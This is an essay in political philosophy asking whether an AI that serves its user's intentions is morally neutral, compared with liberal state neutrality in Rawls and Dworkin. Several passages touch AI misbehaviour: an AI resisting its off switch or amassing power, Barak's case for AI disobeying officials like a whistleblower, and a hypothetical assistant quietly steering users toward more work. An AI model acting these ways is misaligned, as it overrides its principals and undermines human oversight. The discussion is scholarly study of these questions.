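# Is an AI that serves its user's intentions morally neutral? A comparison with liberal neutrality

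## Serving a user's wishes and the state that takes no side

Some of the researchers and companies that build AI assistants hold that an assistant that only tries to do what its user wants takes no moral stance. Political philosophers have debated a similar claim since the 1970s, that a liberal state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. They have raised many objections to the neutral state, and some of these may also apply to the assistant.

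Three people use the same assistant. A founder wants her firm to grow from eleven employees to fifty, and asks for a sales plan, a letter to investors and a list of tasks to delegate. A novice in a religious order, in her trial period before taking vows, wants to learn obedience. She asks for help keeping to the order's timetable, and each evening she uses the assistant to go over the moments when she argued with her superior, or wanted to. A father wants to want less. He would like to turn down a promotion politely, cancel most of his subscriptions and be home by four.

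None of them is asking for anything wicked, and the assistant can help all three, but their ideals conflict. The founder's perfect week is more or less what the father is trying to escape, and the novice hopes to lose the habit of deciding for herself, without which the founder would have no firm. Neutrality between them could mean that the engineers who built the assistant had no wish to produce more founders and fewer novices. It could also mean that the novice gets as much help with her evening review as the founder gets with her sales plan. Or it could mean that all three make equal progress toward their ideals, which is harder to achieve.

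The same three people are also citizens of a state that taxes the founder's profits, the father's salary and the candles that the novice's order sells. The state educated all three as children and now educates the father's children. A government could favour one of them through taxes or schools, for example by taxing candles more heavily than office software or by teaching seven-year-olds that ambition is a virtue. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten describes a common school that tries to avoid such favouritism. Its teachers pass on the general knowledge and skills that pupils will need as citizens and in many different ways of life, without teaching that any one of those ways is the true one.

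### The words

An AI's principal is the person or organisation whose wishes it is meant to serve. Here the founder, the novice and the father are each a principal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that an AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do.

A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living. The founder, the novice and the father each have one. It need not be lofty or worked out. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the examples of a scholar who values contemplation and a beer-drinking television watcher who is fond of saying "That is the life" but could say little more to defend it.

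Philosophers distinguish the good from the right, which is what people owe one another. Choosing between building a company and entering a convent is a question about the good, but whether the founder may cheat her suppliers is a question about the right. No defender of the neutral state thinks the state should be neutral about such cheating.

Liberal neutrality is the doctrine that the state should not take sides between its citizens' permissible conceptions of the good. "Permissible" excludes ways of life that violate other people's rights. Defenders state the doctrine differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) lists several versions. In one, the state may promote the good only if the people under its authority consent. In another, it may do so only where society broadly agrees. In a third, it may not justify its acts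 by conceptions of the good that reasonable people dispute.

Perfectionism is the view that some ways of life are better than others and that institutions may act on this. A perfectionist holds that friendship or knowledge, for instance, is good in itself, even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a perfectionist can also think that many different lives are excellent and that nobody can rank them. They might admire the founder, the novice and the father equally and still think that the state should discourage a fourth person from spending his life gambling.

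Liberal neutrality grew out of religious toleration. According to Richard Arneson's *Liberal Neutrality on the Good* (2003), its defenders see it as a generalization of that ideal. They think the state should stay out of all disputes about what way of life is worthwhile, just as it stays out of disputes between churches. John Rawls, Dworkin and Bruce Ackerman gave the doctrine its modern form in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Joseph Raz and George Sher attacked it. By 2012 Patten, who defends a version of it, thought that even liberals were fast approaching a consensus against it.

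The argument about AI assistants is much newer than the one about the state. It began as an engineering worry that very capable AI systems might work against the aims of the people who built them. Christiano and others thought the urgent task was to get an AI to try to do what its operator wants, and they treated the question of what is worth wanting as separate. That separation makes it easy to conclude that the AI itself takes no side.

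People also speak of neutral AI in a narrower, political sense. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They propose ways to get closer to it, from refusing to answer political questions to setting out every reasonable view. This differs from neutrality between lives, because an assistant could decline to discuss any election and still nudge the father towards the promotion.

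### Five senses of "neutral"

Rawls called the term "neutrality" unfortunate, and part of the trouble is that people use it for at least five things. Public funding for opera shows how they differ. Liberals have long used it as a test case because many countries fund opera and many citizens never go. Suppose a ministry of culture gives ten million a year to an opera house and nothing to any other pastime. The founder, who has no time for opera, helps to pay for it, as do the novice, who is not allowed to go out in the evening, and the father, who would rather have had a swimming pool.

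**Neutrality of aim** means not intending to favour any conception of the good. The minister's grant fails this test if she wants more citizens to live as opera lovers do, but passes if she only wants foreign visitors to fill the hotels. Jack Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, gives a real example of the economic case, noting that some of the public funding for New York's Metropolitan Museum plausibly pays for itself in benefits to the city's economy. Opera lovers still benefit from a grant meant to fill hotels, but as Hume explains, a policy can pass this test while leaving some ways of life better off than others, so long as the state was not aiming at that.

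**Neutrality of justification** means giving reasons that do not assume one conception of the good is better than another. For example, Dworkin held that a government may not defend its spending by assuming that looking at a Titian is more worthwhile than watching football on television. Ackerman, writing for Project Syndicate, compared subsidies for opera and the Roman Catholic High Mass. He thought that anyone who believes the Mass's grandeur entitles it to a subsidy can easily say the same of *The Magic Flute*, but that the matter is less simple for a liberal. According to *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, Rawls's theory is neutral in its justification because his argument for his principles of justice does not presuppose that any conception of a good life is true.

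Aim and justification usually go together, but a policy can have a neutral justification without having a neutral aim. Suppose a minister reads that operagoers rarely get into fights on Saturday nights, and tries to turn as many citizens as she can into operagoers for the sake of public order. The founder, the novice and the father can all share her reason, which does not depend on opera being better than darts. Yet she is deliberately making one way of life more popular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a state promotes a religion to keep the peace, and reports that defenders of neutrality can add a clause to forbid it. Patten instead judges the intention in such cases by its final purpose, so he counts it as neutral and concludes that a test of intentions permits too much.

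**Neutrality of procedure** means deciding by a rule that one can defend without moral values, or only with values such as impartiality. Each of the three ministers so far decided as she saw fit, without following a rule. Suppose instead that the ministry holds a referendum between the opera house and the father's swimming pool, and opera wins. The procedure is neutral because every ballot counts once, and one can defend that way of counting without any opinion about opera. But most of those who voted for opera had neither neutral reasons nor neutral aims, since they thought it a finer thing than swimming and hoped it would spread.

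**Neutrality of treatment** means giving each conception of the good equal help or hindrance, whatever the results. Patten defends this sense and uses a tax example to distinguish it from the others. If the state taxes the goods that one way of life uses at 15 per cent and the goods of a rival at 25 per cent, it treats the rival worse, even if no official thinks less of the rival and nobody changes their way of life. The ten million for opera also fails this test, regardless of which minister approves it or whether hotels are involved.

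The ministry could pass the test in more than one way. It could stop paying for pastimes and leave them to the market. It could provide only services that people in nearly every way of life use, as a city does when its fire brigade covers the synagogue along with every other building. Or it could support many pastimes in different ways, with a skateboard park for some people and a pool for others. In the opera case, the simplest scheme is to divide the ten million equally among all the country's registered societies, so that the opera house gets the same amount as the chess club.

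The equal grant is more than the chess club needs, but the opera house closes because an orchestra costs far more than chessboards. So the grant fails the test of **neutrality of effect**, which means leaving every conception of the good equally likely to gain or keep followers. Patten gives the example of a town that opens a field to any team sport. Softball players and cricketers have the same right to book it, but too few people want cricket to make up a game. The town has treated the two games equally, yet softball has become much easier to play and cricket hardly any easier. Patten counts this as an unequal effect even if neither game gains or loses followers, because he also considers how easy it is for people to live as they want to.

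To pass the test of effect, the ministry would have to give each society whatever sum kept its following level with the others, which would mean a lot of money for opera and almost none for football. The ministry would then be deliberately treating the societies unequally. The rule is not neutral in procedure either, because its defenders must believe that it matters whether each pastime keeps its followers, and this goes well beyond impartiality. Whether the rule is neutral in aim is open to dispute. The officials do not want any pastime to beat the others, but they do fund the opera house to make opera more successful than it would otherwise be.

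Whether an action helps, hinders or has any effect depends on the baseline, the state of affairs with which it is compared. Suppose an opera house has received a grant since 1920. Ending the grant harms opera if the baseline is last year, but merely ends a favour if the baseline is a country without grants.

| Why the opera house gets what it gets | Aim | Justification | Procedure | Treatment | Effect |
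|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister thinks that opera lovers live better | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| The minister wants tourists | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| The minister wants more operagoers and fewer fights | fails | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Voters think opera finer than swimming | fails | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Every society gets the same sum | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
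| Every society gets what keeps followings level | disputed | passes | fails | fails | passes |

No row passes every test. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper about building responsible AI, credits Rawls with the more general claim that nothing can be neutral in procedure, aim and effect together. The six stories about an opera house don't prove that claim, but they suggest that "the policy is neutral" and "the assistant is neutral" are incomplete statements without saying which kind of neutrality is meant.

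A company can build its assistant on the rule "do what the principal wants". The rule is the same for the founder, the novice and the father, and it does not mention growth, obedience or time at home. Is it neutral in any sense that matters? The same questions apply to it as to the ministry: what its makers intended, what reasons they can give for it, whether anyone can defend it without taking a moral position, whether it helps the three users equally, and what happens to their ways of life once millions of people have such an assistant. The rule may be neutral in some of these respects and not in others, and its neutrality in a given respect matters little if nobody had reason to care about that respect.

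## The claim that serving intentions takes no moral stance

Paul Christiano carefully states the rule "do what the principal wants" in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). By "alignment" he means intent alignment, and he calls the principal the "operator". His example is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, or fail to notice that a chore has a bad side effect. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who knew everything about the employer would do the job better but would not be more aligned.

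Suppose the assistant buys apples, thinking that the employer likes them, when in fact the employer prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two ways to ask whether the assistant is trying to do what the employer wants. Taken *de re*, "of the thing", the question is whether the employer wants the particular thing the assistant is trying to do, which is to buy apples, and the answer is no. Taken *de dicto*, "of what is said", the question is whether the assistant is acting under the description "what my employer wants", and the answer is yes. Christiano means his definition *de dicto*. If the novice's AI assistant reminds her before every prayer, when she was hoping to learn to remember them herself, it has misjudged what she wants, but by that definition it is still aligned with her.

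Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, for the whole problem of making advanced AI turn out well, which includes working out what would be good. Christiano left out "the problem of figuring out which thing is right" because he thought the broader definitions included many much less urgent problems, and because he expected those problems to need entirely different techniques. One critic complained under the post that just using the definition felt like agreeing to Christiano's ranking of the problems. Christiano accepted that a definition is a bad way to set priorities and said he should not have put it like that, but he kept the division. People who disagree about which problem matters more still need to be able to discuss the two separately.

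He cared about what people come to value. Speaking to Filan in 2021, he said he feared that AI would change how people work out what they want, and that they would then be content with the result, with nobody outside to notice a mistake. A supporter of his definition thought it would help even with this problem, because an AI with the right motives would probably realise that it should help people understand their own values, and would avoid drastic, irreversible acts in the meantime.

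Under this division, the founder decides whether growth is worth the trouble, and the AI only writes her letter to investors. Few people would say that a human secretary who typed that letter had endorsed growth, and it seems odd to say so of the AI.

### "Value-free" alignment

In *Alignment is not enough* (2023), Alan Chan called this kind of alignment "value-free". He wrote that it does not require anyone to solve hard problems in moral philosophy, such as what values are. He contrasted it with "strong alignment", building an AI to follow humanity's shared values or the values people would hold if they were wiser.

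Chan calls alignment value-free to show how much it leaves open, not to reassure anyone. His essay imagines that a company called Onus announces an aligned AI that can do any economically valuable computer work about as well as a person. Nobody elected Onus's shareholders to represent humanity, so Chan argues that a more democratic body should eventually take control of the AI. Still, he adds in a footnote that alignment in this minimal sense is "basically unobjectionable", apart from general objections to building powerful systems that people can misuse.

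Three sentences before using the word "value-free", Chan defined alignment as getting an AI to do what we want "without it trying to do things basically nobody would want", such as amassing power so that its creators can't turn it off. A reader on the forum LessWrong wondered how anyone could build that without making progress on what counts as a bad thing that nobody would want.

Chan could answer that this is an empirical question about what people want. If almost nobody wants an AI that resists its off switch, one can report that fact without taking a moral position on off switches. That seems right for the off switch, but the answer works less well for the novice, who hopes to lose the habit of deciding for herself. Almost nobody outside a religious order would want that, and someone has to decide whether the AI should therefore refuse to help her.

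Christiano's definition avoids the problem because it has no such clause. Under his definition, an AI that seizes power is misaligned simply because its operator doesn't want it to. So "value-free" fits his wording better than Chan's. But Christiano admitted that "what the operator wants" is hard to define precisely, and in *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2021) call the choice of "what a human wants" as a target an important normative question.

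Other writers have tried to separate the two problems by naming them differently. One proposed "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its creator, owner or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. This writer compared the usual vocabulary to treating car engine design and satellite navigation as one field. An engineer can improve the engine without knowing where the driver is going. The writer thought researchers were neglecting goalcraft and feared that unscrupulous people would end up choosing the goals.

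Ajeya Cotra similarly argues in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* that perfect alignment is not enough to make AI good for the world. She uses the term to mean only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard what their designers intend. A commenter on *New blog: Planned Obsolescence*, a LessWrong post about the blog where her essay appeared, welcomed having separate words for "aligned" and "good" but found the line between them vague. It is hard to give an AI a goal that won't lead to very bad unintended results. The more of those results a designer has to foresee and rule out, the more the job resembles saying what would be good.

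The AI researcher Matthew Barnett distinguished alignment from moral achievement, partly as a prediction. He argued that if researchers learn to make AIs pursue the goals people give them, people will mostly use those AIs to increase their own consumption. He pointed to a breakdown of the median American household's spending in 2019, in which gifts and charity made up 3.1 per cent. He also didn't expect benevolent AIs to sell well, since an employer generally wants a worker who serves the employer, not all of humanity.

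Barnett did not think that selfishness was always bad, but he worried about those it might harm. Most people eat meat even though many dislike the animal suffering involved, and if AIs were more productive when they could suffer, people might accept their suffering too. He concluded that the moral value of alignment was uncertain and might be negative. Barnett and Chan therefore agree that an aligned AI need not embody any moral ideal, and Barnett treats this as a reason to worry about aligned AI.

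### OpenAI and the obedient machine

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its AI models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the models do not judge requests by their benefit to society. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

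A human secretary might refuse to write the father's letter because she thinks he is wasting his talent, and he would ask someone else. A model with the same opinion would refuse every father who asked, and the opinion would come from one company. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco firm. In its view, a good answer mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, then provides the plan. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model begins by asking the user to consider the ethics of selling tobacco.

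OpenAI does not say that its models are free of moral judgement. It sets rules that no user can override, such as those that stop a model from helping to make a bomb. It also says that the meaning of "helpful and safe" is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making". When it is unclear how the Model Spec applies, the model should turn to the preamble, where OpenAI sets out its own goals, including preventing serious harm. The company's view of what is good therefore guides the model in unclear cases. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, which was only that it should not be judging morality "at a very broad level".

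Boaz Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who works on OpenAI's alignment team. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), an essay that gives only his personal views, he says he believes it will be possible to train AIs of any level of intelligence whose sole goal is "maximum obedience to our instructions", which includes following the intent as well as the words. These AIs would not need to have an inherent love of humanity, or even to be incapable of carrying out harmful instructions.

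Barak also finds this frightening. Governments are unlikely to deploy an AI that would leak evidence of illegal spying, as Edward Snowden did, or disobey in a nuclear crisis, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did. Yet he thinks such disobedient employees have been essential to protecting humanity. One remedy he proposes is to require any AI working for a government to put the constitution and other laws first. Such an AI would no longer simply do what an official wanted, and people would have to choose which laws override his wishes.

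### Four claims

People who say that an intention-serving AI takes no moral stance may mean any of four things:

1. The concept of intent alignment contains no values.
2. Research on intent alignment is useful whatever one's values are.
3. The finished AI imposes no values of its own.
4. The reasons for building such an AI assume no contested morality.

Chan claims that the concept of serving intentions involves no moral stance, and Christiano's definition is good evidence for this. The nearest sense of neutrality is procedural, since the same rule covers every principal. But procedural neutrality requires the defence of the rule to be neutral as well as its wording. The rule "Do what the oldest man in the room wants" also contains no conception of the good, yet defending it would require substantial moral argument.

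Christiano makes the claim about research in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT. He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely inoffensive, and that irritated users would then blame alignment itself. The techniques would let a developer decide whether a chatbot writes sexual content or gives opinions on current politics. Christiano had personal views about such decisions, but he did not think it was his business as an alignment researcher to push for them. He thought people ought to agree that customers, developers and regulators should choose how AI systems behave, so that their behavior is not left to accidents of training.

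This resembles the neutrality of treatment a city achieves with its fire brigade, which is useful to people in nearly every way of life. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, doubted in a comment that everyone would find alignment useful, because AI that obeys its developers could concentrate power in very few hands, and on some moral views that could be worse than human extinction. Someone who held such a view might think the research bad even if there was no good alternative to it. Christiano replied that anyone who would rather all humans lost power than some kept it should argue for that openly. He had little sympathy for the position, and thought that people who feared AI's effects should oppose its development or particular uses of it, not hope that nobody could control it. That may be good advice, but it doesn't make the research useful whatever one's values are, because he still has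 to defend a judgement about which of two disasters is worse. If most people share that judgement, as they may well do, he could say that the research is useful on nearly all moral views.

The techniques used to build an AI may also favor some values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses the term "simple thesis" for the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. He suspects that some values would be easier to load than others. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This looks a lot like act utilitarianism, which says that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Gabriel thinks it may be harder to fit the method to a morality of rights, or to the idea that people need only enough of a good thing. The method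 might therefore serve the father badly, since he wants enough and no more. Gabriel was writing before chatbots were common, and the father can now type that he wants to be home by four. But companies still use rewards to train chatbots, so the worry probably still applies, though less than it did.

In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Leonard Dung argues that alignment research is full of value judgments. Researchers often have people rank a model's answers by how helpful, harmless and honest they are, then train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Whether this has made the model "aligned" depends partly on what one counts as helpful. For example, long, nuanced answers might help people more than their ratings suggest, because raters mark them down for being an effort to read. Anyone who believes that will think the training less successful than the ratings suggest.

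A researcher could reply that the results are conditional. They show that a method achieves a given idea of helpfulness, and readers can substitute a different one. Dung answers that researchers seldom write that way. None of the abstracts of the empirical studies he discusses identifies any of its assumptions as ethical or normative. This is a fair complaint about how researchers report their work, though they could fix the problem by stating their assumptions. It also doesn't affect Christiano's definition, which is about trying to do what someone wants and doesn't include harmlessness or honesty.

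OpenAI and Barak come closest to claiming that the finished AI takes no moral stance, though OpenAI qualifies its version with all its rules, and Barak mostly describes what he thinks engineers can build. The claim is about neutrality of aim. An AI whose only goal is to do what its principal wants does not aim to turn novices into founders, and its makers may not have that aim either.

Neutrality of justification would mean that the reasons for building such an AI assume no contested morality. Hardly anyone claims this outright, but Christiano comes nearest. His main reason for working on alignment is that without it AI might cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, and he thought most people could agree that such a catastrophe would be bad. This is a stronger reason to want an AI that doesn't work against its operators than to want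 one that helps with a tobacco plan without comment, because an AI could raise a few ethical questions about cigarettes without threatening human survival.

OpenAI gives a different reason for that: it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Many people share those values, but the novice, who is trying to learn obedience, may not rank them as highly as OpenAI does. So the company relies on values that people can dispute to defend a model that keeps out of moral disagreements.

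Nobody claims neutrality of effect. Christiano, Chan and OpenAI do not predict that founders, novices and contented fathers will stay equally common once everyone has an assistant. Barnett forecasts rising consumption, which would be bad for at least the novice and the father.

### A case in which only the concept is value-free

One can easily move from the claim about the concept to the other three without noticing. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks ambition is the best thing in a human life, and builds an assistant because she wants there to be more founders. Her reason for building it assumes a contested view of the good, so the claim about reasons is false.

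Her researchers get the assistant to try to do what its users want, but their methods work well only for wishes whose fulfilment can be scored, such as increasing revenue or saving time. The founder is delighted, but the novice gets nothing from the research, because nobody has found a way to score obedience. The father is worse off, since his colleagues now use the assistant to answer emails at midnight and his boss has started to expect the same of him. So whether the research is useful depends on one's values.

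The assistant has also learned mostly from ambitious people, and believes that nobody really wants to turn down a promotion. When the father asks for a polite refusal, it assumes that he is tired and writes a letter asking for a week to think it over. As in the apples example, it is trying to do what he wants but is wrong about what that is. If it makes the same mistake with every tired parent, always in the direction of more work, it is imposing an idea of a good life that they did not choose, even if one could call each mistake factual. In that case, the claim about the finished AI is false as well. A better assistant would ask the father what he meant, and Christiano expects an aligned AI to weigh up when to ask. He also expects it to get this wrong sometimes, and this assistant is too confident to see any need to ask.

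The company is hypothetical and need not resemble any real one. Its assistant still meets Christiano's definition, and the example adds no values to that definition.

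## The liberal case for a neutral state

The head of that imaginary company built her assistant because she wanted there to be more founders. Suppose she wins an election, becomes minister of education and still wants this. Liberals who defend the neutral state think she must keep that wish out of her work, however good a founder's life is. They disagree about why, and the two best-known defenders, John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, each changed their reasons over the years.

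### Rawls's first argument

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they chose them "together, in one joint act". The principles would settle everyone's basic rights and how the benefits of cooperation are divided. If the founder, the novice and the father chose knowing who they were, the founder might ask for low taxes on profits and the novice for grants to convents. So Rawls imagines them choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents or conception of the good. He calls this situation the original position.

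Someone who may turn out to be the novice will not agree to a principle that lets the state close convents, and since she may instead turn out to be the founder, she won't agree to compulsory convents either. Rawls thought that anyone who gambled on the official religion being her own would show that she did not take her religion seriously. The people in the original position therefore choose equal basic liberties first, including liberty of conscience. Their second principle requires fair equality of opportunity and permits inequalities of wealth only if they benefit the worst off.

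As an argument for neutrality, this comes to:

1. Principles of justice are fair if people would choose them in a fair situation.
2. The situation is unfair if anyone can tailor the principles to their own class, talents or conception of the good.
3. Behind the veil, nobody can.
4. People there would choose equal liberties and a fair division of resources, and would not choose a principle that ranks ways of life.
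5. So a just state does not build its basic institutions on such a ranking.

The fourth premise depends on what people want when they do not know their own ideals. Rawls answers that they want primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Critics doubt that these goods are equally useful for all plans.

The second premise is harder to accept than it looks. The founder clearly should not use her wealth to rig the principles, since being rich does not give her a better claim to anything. But the novice believes that her faith is true. If she is right, the veil hides the most important fact about how to live, and she may wonder why hiding it makes the choice fairer. Rawls could say that the principles have to be fair between people with different beliefs, but she would still want to know why that fairness matters more here than getting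 the answer right.

Rawls also held that the right is prior to the good. People may pursue whatever ideals they like within the limits of justice, but wishes that require breaking those limits have no weight. If some citizens enjoy discriminating against others, a utilitarian has to count their enjoyment, even if the victims' suffering outweighs it, while Rawls excludes that enjoyment from the start.

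In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) explains that his theory keeps this priority and still uses several ideas of the good, including primary goods and political virtues such as tolerance and a sense of fairness. He was correcting readers who took the priority to mean that a liberal theory could say almost nothing about what is good. Under his theory, the minister of education may teach seven-year-olds to be tolerant, because citizens who share a country need to be, but she may not teach them that ambitious people live best.

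### Rawls's second argument

Rawls originally described a society whose members would all accept his theory as the moral basis of their democracy. In the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), he treats such a society as impossible, because people who are free to think and argue come to hold many different "comprehensive doctrines", his term for broad religious, philosophical or moral views of life. In his 1997 essay *Public Reason Revisited*, he calls this the normal result of free institutions.

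Rawls attributed much of the disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is complicated, and people weigh different kinds of values differently. The founder and the novice could read the same books about ambition, argue about them and still disagree without either being stupid or selfish. Rawls had already proposed in *Justice as Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical* to apply toleration "to philosophy itself", so that the public idea of justice would depend as little as possible on disputed philosophy.

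This led him to an argument about legitimacy:

1. Free people will go on disagreeing, reasonably, about what makes a life good.
2. Political power is coercive, and in a democracy it belongs to all citizens jointly, as equals.
3. On fundamental questions, citizens may use this shared power only on grounds that all of them can reasonably accept.
4. Nobody can expect citizens to accept, as a ground for coercing them, a conception of the good that they reasonably reject.
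5. So the state may not base its constitution or its basic rules of justice on a conception of that kind.

The founder may put all her own savings into her firm without explaining herself to the novice. If they shared a bank account, she would need a reason for investing that money that the novice could also accept, and "growth is the best thing in life" would not be one. Rawls thinks of the power to tax and imprison people in a similar way. Citizens hold it jointly, so its use requires reasons they could all accept.

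This answers the novice's question about the veil. She can go on believing that her faith is true and that those who reject it are wrong. But Rawls asks her to accept that they may be wrong without being unreasonable, and that reasonable people do not use political power to repress each other's reasonable views. That is a substantial moral claim, and a zealot who thinks that saving souls matters more than fair terms between citizens will reject the third premise. Rawls does not try to prove him wrong, and says only that such a doctrine is "politically unreasonable".

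Rawls wanted to show that such a state could last. He hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same political principles for different reasons of their own. A mere truce would be less stable, because each group would tolerate the others only until it was strong enough to stop. The novice might support religious freedom because she thinks God has no use for forced prayers, and the founder might support it because she thinks adults should run their own lives. The novice may regard the shared political reasons as shallow and her religious reasons as the real ones. Rawls sees no conflict in that, because she would have a reason to keep to the principles even if her church became the majority.

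The argument from legitimacy applies only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, which is a narrower scope than the opera examples might suggest. A modest grant to an opera house falls under neither. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), a late restatement of his theory, Rawls allows voters to spend heavily on art and science once they have secured basic justice. His later view is therefore a much clearer objection to an established church than to the ministry's ten million.

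### Why Rawls keeps aim and gives up effect

In the 1988 article, Rawls also claims neutrality of aim between comprehensive doctrines for his theory. He does not claim neutrality of procedure, because his principles express much more than impartiality.

Rawls thinks neutrality of effect is impossible. Any set of basic institutions influences which ways of life gain followers and which die out, and he considers trying to cancel this influence futile. His example is a religious sect that wants to keep its children away from the modern world. The state requires that the children learn about their rights, so that they know, for instance, that leaving the faith is not a crime. Their education is also meant to enable them to support themselves. It is intended to prepare them to be citizens, but some will leave the sect because of what they learned. Rawls accepts this with regret and adds that no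 society can have room for every way of life.

One might object that the state could at least try to reduce an effect it cannot remove, by compensating the sect or helping it recruit. Rawls's reply depends on why a way of life is losing followers. Some ways of life conflict with justice, such as those that require degrading people of another race. Others are permissible but cannot keep their members once people are free to leave. If a religion can survive only by controlling the state, it cannot survive in a just society, and Rawls does not think its members have suffered an injustice. This seems right for a religion that depends on imprisoning heretics, but it is less comforting for a quiet, harmless sect whose children leave for office jobs.

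Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) named two of these ideas "consequential neutrality" (neutrality of effect) and "justificatory neutrality" (neutrality of justification), terms philosophers still use. Joseph Raz had read Rawls as wanting consequential neutrality. Kymlicka argued that this could not be right, because two central parts of Rawls's theory have unequal effects. Freedom of speech and association lets people compare ways of life and abandon the ones they find dull. And if everyone gets a fair share of resources, people with expensive tastes will satisfy fewer of them. A liberal who wanted equal effects would have to give up one or the other.

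Kymlicka also answered communitarians, who thought the neutral state was biased towards individualism because it ignored how much people depend on one another for their values. He replied that liberals only wanted to keep the state from judging ways of life. Under a neutral state, the novice's order may still preach that obedience is best, and the father's friends may still tell the founder that she is wasting her thirties. Kymlicka thought the real choice was where people should argue over ideals, and he preferred churches, clubs and friendships to the government.

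### Dworkin and the wishes of other people

Dworkin (1978), in *Liberalism*, wrote at a time when many people doubted that liberalism was a single theory at all. Liberals held positions on censorship, race and welfare that looked like a mere collection. Dworkin thought that one idea of equality connected them:

1. A government must treat all its citizens as equals, with equal concern and respect.
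2. Its citizens have different conceptions of the good life.
3. If it prefers one conception, because officials think it better or because the majority holds it, it fails to treat the others as equals.
4. So its decisions must be, as far as possible, independent of any particular conception of the good life.

Dworkin knew that his opponents could accept the first premise. They hold that treating people as equals means treating each of them as a good person would wish to be treated, which requires a theory of what a good person is. A minister who respects the gambler as much as anyone else might want him to stop gambling for that reason. So the third premise needs support. Dworkin later argued that no self-respecting person can accept that the life they think best for themselves is base or degrading. This argument is persuasive when the state calls someone's life degrading, but weaker when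 a minister merely thinks opera is a little better than darts, since most darts players could hear this without doubting their own worth.

The same idea of equality made Dworkin suspicious of some votes. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what people want for themselves, from external preferences, which are about what others should do or have. Suppose 100 residents vote on whether to build a swimming pool or an opera house. Forty want to swim and 45 want to go to the opera. The other 15 will use neither building, but they think swimmers are more wholesome than operagoers, so they vote for the pool, which wins by 55 to 45. If only personal preferences counted, the opera house would win by 45 to 40.

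Dworkin argued in several essays of this period that counting the 15 is a kind of double counting. The swimmers' own wishes are counted, and then given extra weight because others approve of them. The operagoers lose because some of their neighbours think less of how they live. He therefore gave external preferences like these no weight in justifying a decision. But a ballot paper doesn't show why someone voted as they did, so these preferences can't be removed from the count. His solution was to give citizens rights, such as free speech, that remove from the majority in advance the decisions most likely to be settled by dislike of other people's lives.

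Not every view about other people should be excluded. Someone who votes to end segregation is also voting about how others should live together. Dworkin would defend that vote on the ground that segregation treats people as inferiors, which is true however many voters want it to end. So the rule against external preferences works only alongside a theory of what equality requires.

Dworkin also gave some weight to effects. In the same essay, he argued that a liberal state could protect wild land from developers without claiming that hikers live better than shoppers. His reasons were that development leads to more development and is hard to reverse, and that eventually nobody is left who knows what the older way of life was like. He concluded that a process that makes some ways of life permanently unavailable is not neutral between them. This is hard to reconcile with a test based only on a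 government's reasons, unless keeping options open is itself a reason that everyone can share.

### Dworkin's new foundation

In lectures around 1990, including *Justice and the Good Life* (1990), Dworkin began to base his defence of liberalism on an account of what it is to live well. He contrasted two views of a good life. On the first, a life is good because of its impact on the world. On the second, which he favoured, living is a challenge, and a good life is a skilful response to it. In the same way, people admire a good dancer for the dancing, even if it leaves nothing behind.

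If he is right, forcing people into a better life usually fails. A founder whom the state has put in a convent may keep the timetable perfectly, but complying with a routine she does not believe in adds nothing to her life. It also follows that justice helps to define the challenge. Living well means doing so with one's fair share of resources, so even someone who thinks only about her own life has a reason to want a just state.

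Dworkin wanted to connect politics with people's personal ideals. Rawls asks citizens to leave their deepest convictions aside when they settle fundamental questions, and some will wonder why. Dworkin could answer that a tolerant state follows from what they already believe about living well, once they think it through.

The change makes the argument easier for some people to reject. The novice could accept the 1978 argument, which concerns only how governments should treat people, but she may not accept that a good life is a skilful performance. Perhaps she thinks that even reluctant prayer is good for the soul, and came to the convent partly to lose her pride in praying skilfully. If the case for neutrality rests on the challenge account, the state is asking her to accept neutrality because of an ethical theory that conflicts with her own.

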